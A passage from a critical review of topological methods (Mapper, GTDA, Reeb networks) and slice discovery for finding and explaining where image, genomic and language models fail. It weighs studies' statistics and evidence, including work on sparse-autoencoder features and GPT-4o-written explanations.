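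Both versions used commercial software from Ayasdi, whose method for finding groups is patented. Other researchers can run Mapper with free software, but they may get different groups.

### Slice discovery

A larger field, slice discovery, has the same goal and mostly does without Mapper. A slice is a subset of the data, such as photographs of stop signs in snow. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) looks for slices that satisfy

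average loss in the slice > average loss overall + ε,

where the loss measures the error and ε is a chosen margin. The slice should also be coherent, so that a person can describe what its members have in common.

*HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. Older methods cluster the failures by their embeddings, and a person or a captioning model then describes each cluster. Newer ones tag the images with attributes such as "snow", then search for combinations of tags on which the model makes many errors. Fibres of Failure is closer to the older approach, but adds a correction layer and a graph of how the groups overlap.

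In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on datasets with known failure groups. In Waterbirds, for example, these are land birds on water and water birds on land. For each group, they took the best-matching slice and counted how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the group. The table shows the average share for ordinary networks.

| Method | Waterbirds | Faces (CelebA) | Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | Sums of two digits |
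|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| K-means clustering | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Domino groups images that have similar embeddings and similar errors, whereas K-means ignores the errors. This supports using the error to form groups, as Fibres of Failure does. But Spotlight, which looks for dense regions with high loss, did little better than K-means, so using the error isn't enough by itself. Even Domino's slices contained many unrelated images. On Waterbirds, only 5 per cent of the images in its best-matching slices belonged to the known groups.

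Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 0.78 and 1.00, but it works only on networks that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and needs labels for these concepts. The comparison did not include any methods based on Mapper. *GH-ESD* (2025) also criticises benchmarks of this kind for relying on simplified misleading cues, such as a bird's background.

Results on medical images are more encouraging. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), slice discovery found groups of chest X-rays on which accuracy was below 60 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for most groups. Dividing the X-rays by recorded patient information did not reveal these weak groups. However, the groups didn't correspond well to age, sex or ethnicity, which makes them harder to explain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that such groups may make little clinical sense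 and may not help improve the model.

Methods based on embeddings can also miss some kinds of error. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how a machine recorded an X-ray. If such a difference causes errors but barely affects the embeddings, clustering them won't reveal it, and neither will Mapper or GTDA.

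### From a group to a reliable explanation

Even a coherent group can mislead the person who looks at it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detection model failed. They then tested the model on other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these than on all photographs of the same object.

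By this standard, 73 per cent of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49 per cent for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35 per cent for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice were correct 60 per cent of the time, about the same as for all slices from the two methods. The three people who saw each slice all agreed on a description in only a quarter of cases.

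Johnson and colleagues suggest that these methods select the failures within a larger group, even if the model does well on the rest. Fibres of Failure has the same problem because it separates failures from successes by design. For example, a failure group may consist of 5s with closed loops, but the network could still classify most such 5s correctly.

Chance can also produce groups with high error rates. Suppose a model is wrong on 30 per cent of all inputs, whatever their type. If we form 40 random groups of 20 inputs, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one group has an error rate of 50 per cent or more.

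This matters for Cobalt, a tool from BluelightAI, which Gunnar Carlsson founded. Cobalt builds a topological graph of the data and lists regions with many errors. In a 2025 demonstration, *Evaluating LLM Hallucinations with BluelightAI Cobalt*, it found five groups of questions on which a small language model was 22 to 44 per cent accurate, compared with 67 per cent overall. BluelightAI considers these good estimates for each type of question because the groups contain similar questions. But Cobalt chose the groups for their high error rates on these same questions, so the model's true accuracy on each type is probably higher. The company reports no check on new questions.

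Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose such a check in *Measurement Under Selection*. For each property on a list, such as whether a question is long, they compare the model's error rates on questions with and without it. They then shuffle the properties among the questions to see how large a difference chance can produce. A property that passes this test must also show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on questions they had set aside.

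In a test with questions about linked tables, the model was wrong on 65 per cent of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5 per cent of the others. This pattern passed both checks. The slice-finding method SliceLine also found groups with high error rates on two public benchmarks. The rates were 55 to 57 per cent on the first, compared with 44 per cent overall, and 85 to 93 per cent on the second, compared with 51 per cent overall. Repantis and colleagues did not test these groups directly, but none of the properties on their own list passed. In a separate analysis, one property's difference shrank from 36 percentage points to 5 on the questions they had set aside.

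Their check misses many real problems in small datasets. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, it rarely confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 points. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points, depending on the dataset, for the check to detect it about 80 per cent of the time.

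## What does it reveal about how a model decides?

Analysts also use these graphs to infer which input features a model relies on. In the Reeb network of Imagenette, Liu and colleagues found church interiors in one component and exteriors in others, although the model predicted "church" for nearly all of them. Golf ball images split into close-ups of one ball, pictures of many balls, balls on grass and people playing golf. Some "parachute" photographs showed little except sky, and in some groups of English springers, a breed of dog, the background filled most of the picture.

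The model may recognise the parachute photographs by the parachute or by the sky behind it. Most pictures of parachutes contain both, so a group of them can't show which one the model uses.

### Three image classifiers on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues used the same approach to find out why some classifiers do better than others. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, AlexNet classifies about 60 per cent of test images correctly, ResNet-50 about 75 per cent and VOLO about 87 per cent. They built one Reeb network for AlexNet and ResNet and another for ResNet and VOLO, each with 1.33 million images, and examined three classes in detail.

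| Class | Models | Where they agree | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver | AlexNet and ResNet | Both do well if the handle and tip are clearly visible | AlexNet tends to fail if only the tip or part of the handle is visible, or if a person is using the screwdriver |
| Hook | ResNet and VOLO | Both do well on a single hook | ResNet often predicts "chain" if a chain is also present, and has trouble with partly visible, oddly shaped or numerous hooks |
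| Desktop computer | ResNet and VOLO | Their overall accuracy is similar | VOLO tends to predict "desktop computer" for cluttered desks, while ResNet's predictions vary more |

In the desktop computer example, two models with similar accuracy make different mistakes. Many of the disputed photographs contain several objects, and some labeled "mouse" also show a monitor or keyboard. Liu and colleagues conclude that other objects affect VOLO's predictions less than the other model's. But a model that predicted "desktop computer" for every cluttered desk would look equally consistent, even on photographs where the mouse is the main subject.

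The design also favours the newer model in each pair, because its embeddings determine which images are neighbours. Each group therefore contains images that the newer model represents similarly, so its predictions within the group will tend to agree even if it isn't more accurate. Rebuilding the graph from the older model's embeddings would show whether the same patterns appear. All but 50,000 of the images are training images, so the groups mostly show how the models treat images they have already learned from.

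### Position in the BRCA1 gene

In the BRCA1 study, the embeddings come from Enformer, the network that predicts gene activity from DNA. Liu and colleagues coloured the Reeb network by the location of each variant and found that different components correspond to different regions of the gene. They then examined the region that encodes amino acids 1,646 to 1,849 of the protein, because its three-dimensional structure is known. In this region, variants in different exons, the separate protein-coding stretches of a gene, were in different parts of the network.

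To check that this wasn't chance, Liu and colleagues shuffled the embeddings among the variants 10,000 times, each time building a new neighbour graph and running GTDA again. A shuffled graph counted as sensitive to location if one component had more than 40 variants in these exons and more than half of them were in the same exon. None of the shuffled graphs met this standard.

The test shows that GTDA doesn't produce the pattern from random data, but it is a weak test. Shuffling removes every connection between a variant's embedding and its position, so even embeddings that reflect position only roughly could pass. These embeddings are bound to reflect position, because Enformer reads a very long stretch of DNA centred on the variant and so gets almost the same input for two variants ten letters apart. Liu and colleagues themselves call the result "not surprising", since most variants change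 only one or two letters of this long sequence.

They also interpret the groups as evidence that the map captures structures within the protein. However, each exon is a stretch of the gene, so any method that groups variants by position will tend to separate the exons, and therefore the parts of the protein they encode. A better test would cut the gene into stretches with about as many variants as the components have, and check whether the components match the protein's structure better than these stretches do.

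### The comparison with t-SNE and UMAP

Liu and colleagues also measured how clearly each method shows a variant's position. For every variant, they found all the others within three links and calculated the share that start within 1,000 letters of it. For variants in the exons of the region with known structure, they also calculated the share in the same exon. A variant with fewer than five others within three links scored zero, so that Mapper's many tiny pieces would not score well by chance.

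GTDA did best on both measures, and the differences from Mapper, t-SNE and UMAP were far too large to be due to chance. But the original neighbour graph, which GTDA takes as its input, already scored much higher than randomly rewired graphs. So most of the pattern existed before any topological step. GTDA strengthened it, perhaps partly by leaving smaller neighbourhoods.

The comparison was also uneven. For t-SNE and UMAP, Liu and colleagues linked each variant to its five nearest neighbours in the two-dimensional plot. For GTDA, they used links based on 128 numbers per variant rather than distances in its two-dimensional plot. UMAP separated the exons better when given more dimensions, up to about ten. The ten-dimensional version also scored better than the two-dimensional one on both measures, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it against GTDA.

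The result is still useful for visualization, because people can't view a ten-dimensional plot. It doesn't show that GTDA finds structure that UMAP would miss if it used more than two dimensions.

### Mutation types

Position did not explain every prediction. In one component, Liu and colleagues found both harmful and non-harmful predictions within a stretch of about 17 amino acids. The variants predicted to be non-harmful all replaced a single DNA letter, while the others inserted, deleted or duplicated letters. This difference makes biological sense because cells read the coding parts of a gene in groups of three letters, so inserting or deleting one letter changes every group after it.

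The pattern holds for the gene as a whole:

| Prediction | Single-letter changes | Other changes | Share of other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,506 | 3,986 | 73% |
| Non-harmful | 16,208 | 1,338 | 8% |

Liu and colleagues give the shares as 72 and 5 per cent, but the second figure doesn't match their counts. The counts also imply that a simple rule calling single-letter changes non-harmful and all others harmful would agree with 88 per cent of the predictions.

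However, the table counts predictions after GTDA has corrected them, and on the training half these almost always match the true labels. The table therefore partly describes which variants ClinVar lists as harmful rather than how the model decides. Counting the logistic regression's original predictions would avoid this problem.

Mutation types can be counted without a graph, but the graph drew attention to a place where the predictions differed although the positions were nearly the same. It can also reveal exceptions. In one component, the model predicted that 34 of the 40 insertions, deletions and similar changes were non-harmful, compared with a quarter of such changes overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model behaves differently there, but they don't investigate why. Perhaps many of these variants lie outside the exons, where an insertion is less likely to damage the protein.

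### Changing one feature at a time

A group shows which features and predictions occur together. To find out whether a feature causes a prediction, one has to change only that feature and run the model again.

One could edit the chain out of each hook photograph and see whether ResNet's prediction changes from "chain" to "hook". Removing another object of similar size would serve as a control, since any edit can affect a classifier's prediction. If the prediction stays "chain", the cause may be something that photographs of chains and hooks share, such as a metal surface. One could also cover the handle in screwdriver photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly, and replace the sky in the parachute photographs.

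The BRCA1 model is even easier to test, because Enformer accepts any DNA sequence. One could replace a deletion with a single-letter change at the same position, then make the same kind of change at many positions along the gene. These tests would separate the effect of mutation type from that of position, which the Reeb network can't do. Liu and colleagues report no such experiments, so their interpretations of the groups remain hypotheses.

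### Comparing explanations with Mountaineer

Some methods try to measure directly how much each feature of an input contributed to the prediction, and give it a number called an attribution. For a loan applicant, the attribution might be 0.4 for income and −0.2 for a recent credit inquiry. LIME, a popular method, makes small changes to the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Gradient methods calculate how quickly the prediction changes with each feature. Different methods often give different attributions for the same prediction.

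*Mountaineer* (Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2024) is an interactive tool for comparing explanation methods. It builds on GALE, an earlier technique that makes a Mapper graph for each method. GALE uses an input's attributions as its position and the predicted probability as the lens, so each node is a group of inputs with similar predictions and explanations. When the user selects a node in one graph, Mountaineer highlights the same inputs in a second graph and shows which feature values distinguish them.

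The tool also measures how much two graphs differ in shape, using the bottleneck distance. To compute it, the tool pairs the branches and loops of the two graphs so that the largest mismatch is as small as possible. The distance is the size of that mismatch. An unpaired branch or loop also counts as a mismatch, which grows with the range of lens values the branch or loop spans.

In the first case study, Solunke and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on a small neural network that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. The data contained 9,871 applications with 24 features. For five methods, including LIME, the graphs were simple lines. The graph for Vanilla Gradient had one loop, and the graph for SmoothGrad had three.

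A loop means that two routes lead from lower to higher predicted probabilities, with different explanations along each. Applicants on one side of the Vanilla Gradient loop had a recent credit inquiry, and this feature mattered most to their predictions. It hardly mattered for applicants on the other side, whose last inquiry was longer ago.

Earlier work had already shown that the five methods approximate the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, while the other two approximate the gradient itself. If the time since the last inquiry is close to zero, the product is also close to zero, however large the gradient is. The five methods therefore miss a feature that matters only when its value is low. The case study confirms that Mountaineer can recover a known difference and show which applicants it affects. A plot of each feature's attribution against its value might have shown the same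 thing, and one of the experts who tried the tool suggested adding such plots.

A more serious weakness is that the bottleneck distance does not reflect which features matter. Suppose two methods give every applicant the same attributions, except that one swaps the values for income and age. The distances between applicants stay the same, so the two Mapper graphs are identical and the bottleneck distance is zero, even though the methods give different attributions for every applicant.

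In the second case study, Solunke and colleagues trained six models to predict whether adults in New York State have a job, using census survey data on 159,299 people. The two most similar graphs were those of logistic regression and a neural network, even though years of schooling was among the most important features for the neural network and ranked seventh for logistic regression. The most important feature for logistic regression was whether a person has cognitive difficulties. Logistic regression also has the same explanation for everyone, because Solunke and colleagues used its fixed coefficients as attributions.

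Browsing the graphs was more informative than comparing distances. In four of the six graphs, one branch contained young, unmarried people, mostly male, with below-average schooling. Almost none of them had jobs. The four models gave them low probabilities of employment, but logistic regression classified them all as employed.

One of these four graphs had a further branch of young people with cognitive difficulties, which led Solunke and colleagues to check how all six models classify people with such difficulties. The test data included 2,745 of them, of whom 14.5 per cent had jobs. The models classified between 74 and about 95 per cent of those with jobs as unemployed. Solunke and colleagues regard this as a sign of discrimination. The finding is serious, but some of the error follows from the low employment rate, since a model that can't distinguish who in a group has a job will be most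 accurate if it predicts "unemployed" for everyone. Comparing this group with others that have similarly low employment would show how much of the error is specific to cognitive difficulties.

The evaluation consisted of interviews with three experts after a guided demonstration of the loan example. They found the tool intuitive and useful, although one who mainly uses a single explanation method saw little need for it in routine work. The evaluation did not compare how the experts performed tasks with and without the tool, so it is unclear whether Mountaineer leads to faster or more accurate conclusions. When two explanation methods disagree, Mountaineer shows where, but not which one describes the model correctly.

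### The shape of the data from layer to layer

A Reeb network usually shows the embeddings from a single layer. Other researchers follow the data through all the layers to see how a network separates the classes. Suppose class A lies between −1/3 and 1/3 on a line, and class B has two pieces, one from −1 to −2/3 and one from 2/3 to 1. No single cut separates A from B. But if a layer replaces each number x with its absolute value |x|, it folds the line at zero. The two pieces of B merge into one, and a cut at 1/2 now separates the classes.

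In 2020 Naitzat and colleagues reported that deep networks simplify data in this way as it passes through their layers. They used persistent homology to count the pieces and loops in each layer, but these counts don't show whether a loop in one layer is the same as a loop in the layer before.

*Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) presents a method for tracking how the pieces and loops in the data change from layer to layer. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are networks in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Layer persistence applies persistent homology to each layer separately, while MLP persistence links the layers and records where each piece or loop first appears and where it ends. A trajectory graph then shows each layer's clusters as nodes, with an edge from each cluster to the one its points join in the next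 layer.

Paluzo-Hidalgo first tested the method on two classes that form concentric circles. The network had one hidden layer with three units and classified every point correctly. Layer persistence showed two clear loops in both the input and the hidden layer. MLP persistence, however, showed that only one loop continued into the hidden layer, while the other disappeared and a new one appeared.

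The apparent change in topology must come from how the method connects nearby points, which depends on a distance that Paluzo-Hidalgo chose for each layer. The layer itself can stretch and bend the circles but can't break or merge them. Its hidden units use the sigmoid function, which always rises, so it could send two different points to the same place only if all three units responded to a single direction in the plane. Such a network could not have separated the circles, because they overlap along any one direction.

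In the second test, the network had to classify 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions, each described by 21 features, as normal or concerning. The first network had four hidden layers. All the topological changes occurred in the first three, so Paluzo-Hidalgo concluded that the network was larger than necessary. A new network with one hidden layer reached 96 per cent accuracy.

This goes further than most work of this kind because it uses an observation about topology to change the model. But Paluzo-Hidalgo gives no accuracy for the larger network, so it is unclear whether the smaller one is less accurate. One hidden layer is often enough for a small table of data, and anyone could have tried that without topology. A stronger test would check, across many datasets, whether the method predicts how many layers each one needs.

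*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) avoids having to choose distances between a layer's outputs. The method applies to networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and acts as a linear map plus a constant on each one. The network can change the topology of the data only by giving different inputs the same output. This happens when it flattens a region or when the outputs of two regions overlap.

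Beshkov uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to check whether a point in one region has the same output as some point in another. The method then treats points with the same output as a single point and counts the pieces and loops of the resulting space. In the example with |x|, which two ReLU units can compute, it would join each x to −x. This resembles the construction of a Reeb space, except that points with equal values don't have to lie in the same connected piece to be joined.

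On small datasets with known topology, Beshkov found that networks simplify data much more gradually than Naitzat and colleagues had reported. Persistent homology responds to geometry, such as curvature, as well as topology, and geometry can change from layer to layer while the topology stays the same. Some of the simplification in earlier studies may therefore have been geometric. Beshkov's method is too slow for inputs with many dimensions, so it can't yet show whether image classifiers also simplify data gradually. It also assumes that the data within each region form a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes.

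### Can topology explain a prediction?

Even an accurate description of the data's shape may not explain why a model makes a prediction. Many explanations cite causes, but Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues in the philosophy journal Synthese that topological facts can explain a network's behaviour without doing so. The argument uses a schema by the philosopher Daniel Kostić. Having a topological property F explains why a system has an observable property G if:

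1. the system has F;
2. it has G;
3. if it had a different topological property instead of F, it would not have had G;
4. the fact that it has F answers the question of why it has G.

The third condition rules out mere correlations. A falling barometer reliably signals a storm, but holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm.

Rabiza's clearest example comes from a 2014 blog post by Christopher Olah and uses the two classes on a line described above. Suppose the network has one hidden unit whose output always rises or always falls with x. The network can divide the line at only one point, so it can't separate A from both pieces of B. With two hidden units, one can switch on at −1/2 and the other at 1/2, and A is where only the first is on. Having only one unit explains the failure because no amount of training could overcome that limit. The limit is mathematical, so confirming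 the third condition doesn't require an experiment.

A network needs n + 1 hidden units to separate n-dimensional data in arrangements like Olah's, where one class surrounds the other. Rabiza generalises this to all n-dimensional data, which is too broad, because a network needs no hidden layer if a straight cut separates the two classes.

One objection is that most topological studies of neural networks report only correlations. Rabiza largely accepts this and calls their results candidate explanations. But support for the third condition can come from mathematics, simulations or well-established theory as well as from experiments. Experiments are difficult here because changing the shape of a network's embeddings also changes many of their other properties. They are easier when the input is a graph. CF-GNNExplainer, for example, searches for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes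 a graph neural network's prediction, and reruns the network to confirm the change.

Another objection is that these explanations are really mechanistic, meaning that they describe a system's parts and how they interact. Adding a hidden unit, for instance, changes the network's mechanism. Rabiza replies that the two kinds of explanation can coexist and answer different questions. Tracing every interaction in a network with billions of parameters may be impossible, but a single property of the whole network may still account for what it does. This would be an advantage only for properties that meet the third condition.

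Rabiza concludes that a Mapper graph of a model's predictions does not reveal how the model decides. In the example, a 2024 study by Spannaus and colleagues, a model sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Posts from a group on atheism and a group on religion formed scattered, overlapping clusters, and the model often misclassified them. Spannaus and colleagues didn't test whether changing the clusters would change the errors. Rabiza adds that Mapper only summarises the model's behaviour and has no influence on it.

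Changing the group size at which GTDA stops splitting can change the whole Reeb network without changing any of the model's predictions, so the predictions can't depend on the shape of the Reeb network.

They could still depend on something that the network displays, and Rabiza distinguishes a topological property from the graph that makes it visible. Unless its weights are very large, a model's last layer can't turn a tiny difference between embeddings into a large difference between class scores, so two photographs with almost identical final embeddings must get almost identical scores. This is a mathematical constraint, like the one in Olah's example, but it concerns distance rather than topology, and it doesn't show which features of the photographs made their embeddings similar.

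One could test whether topology matters by retraining a model so that two classes that overlap in its embeddings form separate components, then checking whether the model confuses them less often. The retraining would have to keep the distances within each class roughly the same, because changing those distances could also reduce errors.

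## What has it shown about language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an embedding for each token at every layer. The nodes of a Mapper graph can therefore be groups of whole texts, single words, or features that a second network has learned to detect in the embeddings. The work on whole texts is the most informative about predictions because it compares the groups with both the model's output and the true labels.

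### Tweets that divide annotators

*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) used Mapper to study how a model handles tweets on which people disagree. Their dataset has 10,753 English tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US presidential election and racial justice. Five annotators judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority decided its label.

Rair and colleagues used RoBERTa-Large, a model that computes embeddings of text but does not generate text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,592 of the tweets. For each test tweet, they took the final embedding of a marker at the start of the text. The classifier predicts from the 1,024 numbers in this embedding.

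They built separate graphs for tweets on which the annotators split 3 to 2, 4 to 1 and 5 to 0. Each graph used one of six lenses:

- the position along the line between the average embeddings of the two classes
- the first principal component
- the largest cosine distance to any training tweet
- the length of the embedding, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers
- a random direction
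- another random direction

Every lens had 40 bins with 30 per cent overlap. Rair and colleagues clustered the tweets in each bin with HDBSCAN, a method that adapts to local differences in density. A cluster could have as few as two tweets.

They measured the graphs in three ways:

- **Component purity** is the share of a component's tweets that belong to its most common class, either by prediction or by true label. A tweet counts once for every node that contains it.
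- **Edge agreement** is the share of edges that join two nodes with the same most common true label.
- **Majority match** is the share of components whose most common predicted class is also their most common true class.

Suppose a component has two nodes, one with tweets 1, 2 and 3 and the other with tweets 3, 4 and 5. The model predicts "not offensive" for all five, but the true label of tweets 4 and 5 is "offensive". The component's purity is 100 per cent by prediction and 67 per cent by true label (4/6, because tweet 3 counts twice). The edge's two nodes don't agree by true label, because most tweets in one are "not offensive" and most in the other are "offensive". The majorities match, because "not offensive" is the component's most common class by both prediction and true label.

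The table shows the model's accuracy and the share of components that were at least 90 per cent pure, averaged over the six lenses. All figures except the number of tweets are percentages.

| Annotators | Test tweets | Pure by prediction | Pure by true label | Majority match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 856 | 98.0 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 61.5 |
| 4 to 1 | 909 | 98.0 | 54.8 | 94.1 | 82.2 |
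| 5 to 0 | 1,292 | 99.5 | 81.8 | 97.1 | 95.4 |

Fine-tuning raised both component purity and edge agreement, but least for tweets that split annotators 3 to 2. Rair and colleagues conclude that the model sorts even ambiguous tweets into regions and confidently makes one prediction for each region. They think this explains why the model is overconfident where annotators disagree. For example, three of the five annotators found a tweet accusing Florida's governor of trying to kill people offensive, but the model gave "not offensive" a probability of 96.4 per cent.

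### Why the predictions look so uniform

This design almost guarantees high purity by prediction. The classifier uses the same embeddings that Mapper clusters, and fine-tuning moves the embeddings of the two classes apart, so tweets with similar embeddings usually get the same prediction. Even the graphs with random lenses had about 95 per cent pure components on the most disputed tweets, so the purity comes mainly from the embeddings rather than the choice of lens.

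The percentages also give a component of two tweets the same weight as one of two hundred, and the smaller one is pure whenever its two predictions agree. Rair and colleagues don't report the sizes of the components.

Discarding isolated tweets as noise may raise purity further. With the first two lenses, HDBSCAN discarded 26 to 27 per cent of the most disputed tweets, and Rair and colleagues note that tweets near the boundary between the classes are more likely to be discarded. This can't fully explain the purity, because the distance lens discarded only 3.8 per cent and all its components were still pure by prediction.

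Other models don't always show high purity. For two smaller models, BERT-Base and DistilBERT, only 59 and 63 per cent of the components, respectively, were pure by prediction on the most disputed tweets. Their accuracy on these tweets was about 61 per cent, almost the same as RoBERTa-Large's. These figures contradict Rair and colleagues' claim that all their models share a pattern of near-perfect purity.

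Purity also doesn't measure confidence. A component would be 100 per cent pure even if the model gave "not offensive" a probability of only 51 per cent for every tweet in it. A few examples with probabilities above 96 per cent don't show how common such confidence is. Comparing the model's average probability with its accuracy at each level of agreement would test the claim directly, without a graph.

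### How much of the gap follows from accuracy

Much of the gap between the two kinds of purity follows from the model's low accuracy. If the model predicts the same class for every tweet in a component, the component can be pure by true label only if nearly all of these predictions are right or nearly all are wrong. This is unlikely when the model is right only 61.5 per cent of the time.

The next table shows how often at least 90 per cent of the examples in a component would share a true label if they all had the same prediction and the errors were scattered at random.

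| Tweets in the component | 3 to 2 split (61.5% accuracy) | Full agreement (95.4% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 91% |
| 3 | 29% | 87% |
| 5 | 10% | 79% |
| 10 | 6% | 93% |

The reported 31.5 and 81.8 per cent lie within these ranges. A mixture of small and medium-sized components could produce both figures even if the regions had no special relation to ambiguity. The dataset's creators had already reported a similar drop in accuracy in 2021.

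The majority match is also less informative than it seems. Rair and colleagues define it over all components in the main text, but according to an appendix they calculated it only among pure ones. With the length lens, for example, 15.4 per cent of the components were pure by true label and the majority match was 50 per cent. These figures fit a graph with 13 components, where two were pure and one of those two matched. The average of 77.7 per cent is therefore based partly on very small counts.

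The components that fail to match may be the most useful for finding errors. If a component is pure by both measures but the majorities differ, the model is wrong about nearly every tweet in it. One of the random lenses produced such components even among tweets that all five annotators agreed on. Rair and colleagues take their examples from components with mixed labels and don't examine these pure but mismatched ones.

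Rair and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task and one dataset, with mostly general-purpose lenses. Because Mapper is sensitive to its settings, they advise readers to trust comparisons between graphs more than the shape of any single graph. They note that their measures show correlations and don't directly reflect accuracy, and that purer components after fine-tuning could also be a sign of overfitting. They call for statistical checks and comparisons with other kinds of graph.

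The separate graphs for each level of agreement also don't show whether the disputed tweets lie between the two classes or deep inside them. A single graph of all 3,057 test tweets, coloured by agreement, would show this.

### Language models that describe the graph

Graphs of single words can have hundreds of nodes, and someone has to read each node's sentences to find what they have in common. *TopoBERT* (Rathore, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced an interactive tool for exploring how fine-tuning changes word embeddings, but experts still had to do this reading. *Explainable Mapper*, first released in July 2025, uses the language model GPT-4o to do part of it.

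The tool's main lens is the length of a word's embedding. The user selects a part of the graph, such as a node, a path or a component, and an "explanation agent" gives GPT-4o the words in that part with their sentences. GPT-4o then writes a summary of at most 50 words on how those words are used and adds three keywords.

A "verification agent" then checks whether the summary is stable:

1. GPT-4o writes five variants of each sentence, changing one word or rephrasing the sentence but keeping the word under study.
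2. The agent keeps a variant only if the embedding of the word under study stays close to the others in the node.
3. GPT-4o summarises the variants with the same prompt as before.
4. The agent scores how similar the two summaries are, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

A high score is weak evidence that a summary is correct, because the variants resemble the original sentences by design. A vague summary such as "words used in economic contexts" would also still fit after most small changes. *Explainable Mapper* warns that a stable summary is not necessarily correct. One could test correctness by giving a person or another model the summary and asking which of several new words belong in the node.

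One case study examined BERT fine-tuned to classify the meanings of prepositions, such as whether "since" refers to time ("since Monday") or to a cause ("since it was raining"). In the first layer, the graph mixed the two uses of "since". In layer 6, they lay towards opposite ends of a path, and in layer 12, they were in separate components. The separation in layer 12 is unsurprising, because fine-tuning had trained the model to distinguish these meanings.

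The supplement to *Explainable Mapper* comes closer to diagnosing errors. It describes a path on which the label of "to" changes from "Goal" to "Organization", mostly in sentences about education. It suggests that the model has trouble separating the two labels and that more such examples might help. But the classifier may still separate words with different labels that share a node, so a mixed node doesn't prove that the model misclassifies them. The supplement reports neither the predictions for these words nor the results of adding examples.

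In another case, the diagnosis depended on how the graph was built. Three labels shared a component in a graph built with balls instead of bins, which is interpreted in the supplement as a sign that the model confuses them. In an ordinary Mapper graph of the same layer with 80 bins, these labels were almost completely separate.

Six experts tried the tool on BERT-base and made 26 attempts to interpret part of a graph. They accepted GPT-4o's explanation in 19 cases, rejected it in three, and were undecided or gave no verdict in four. In the supplement's list of cases, experts who had formed a specific idea beforehand accepted the explanation in four of seven cases, while those with only a general idea or none accepted it in 15 of 19. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the worry that people accept a plausible summary more readily when they have nothing to compare it with.

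One rejected explanation had a stability score of 0.92. It described one group of sentences about resources as concerning "abundance or lack" and another as concerning "scarcity", and the expert couldn't see the difference. Even so, this poor explanation led the expert to reread the sentences and realize that the groups were less distinct than they had first appeared.

### Graphs of learned features

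A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list that can contain many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it is active only when the text involves one recognisable concept, such as a day of the week. Researchers usually have a language model write a short explanation of each feature, based on the texts that activate it most.

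Since 2025, Gunnar Carlsson, one of Mapper's inventors, and colleagues have organised these features into topological graphs whose nodes are groups of similar features instead of groups of texts. *Geometry of Features in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes this as applying the method to the columns of a data table instead of its rows. One can then colour each node by the average activity of its features on a chosen set of texts. Comparing the graph's colours for questions that a model answers correctly with its colours for those it gets wrong would show which groups of features are associated with errors.

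The post's own examples only describe features in GPT-2-small, a language model released in 2019. Along one branch of the graph, the features go from general ideas to actions and then to particular people and organisations. However, this description covers only selected features. The node with people and organisations also has many features for mathematics and programming, and the one with actions also has features for sports and video games. A reader could probably find other patterns along the same branch.

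*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, another post from this line of work, describes a similar progression in features related to connections between things. More usefully, a commenter on the post noticed a large group of features that respond to the previous token, and found that the automatic explanations of most of them were wrong. A person checking one feature at a time could easily miss such a systematic mistake. But the mistake is in the explanations, not in GPT-2's predictions, and researchers already knew of similar features.

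This finding is a reason for caution about tools that depend on automatic explanations. One such tool, presented in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses them to select features of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The user supplies concepts such as "honey" or "fox", and the tool retrieves the features whose explanations are most similar in meaning.

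Yan and colleagues then build a ball mapper graph, a variant that needs no lens. This method covers the features with overlapping balls of a chosen radius and draws a node for each ball. The tool shrinks the balls until none contains more than a set number of features (five by default).

In this graph, features for food and electronic devices were mixed in early layers and more separate in later ones. One node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which connected food with animals. Searching for "fox" consistently brought up features for Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. This may reflect something about the model or how the tool matches words to explanations. Yan and colleagues name the quality of the automatic explanations as a key limitation.

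### Tracing features through the layers

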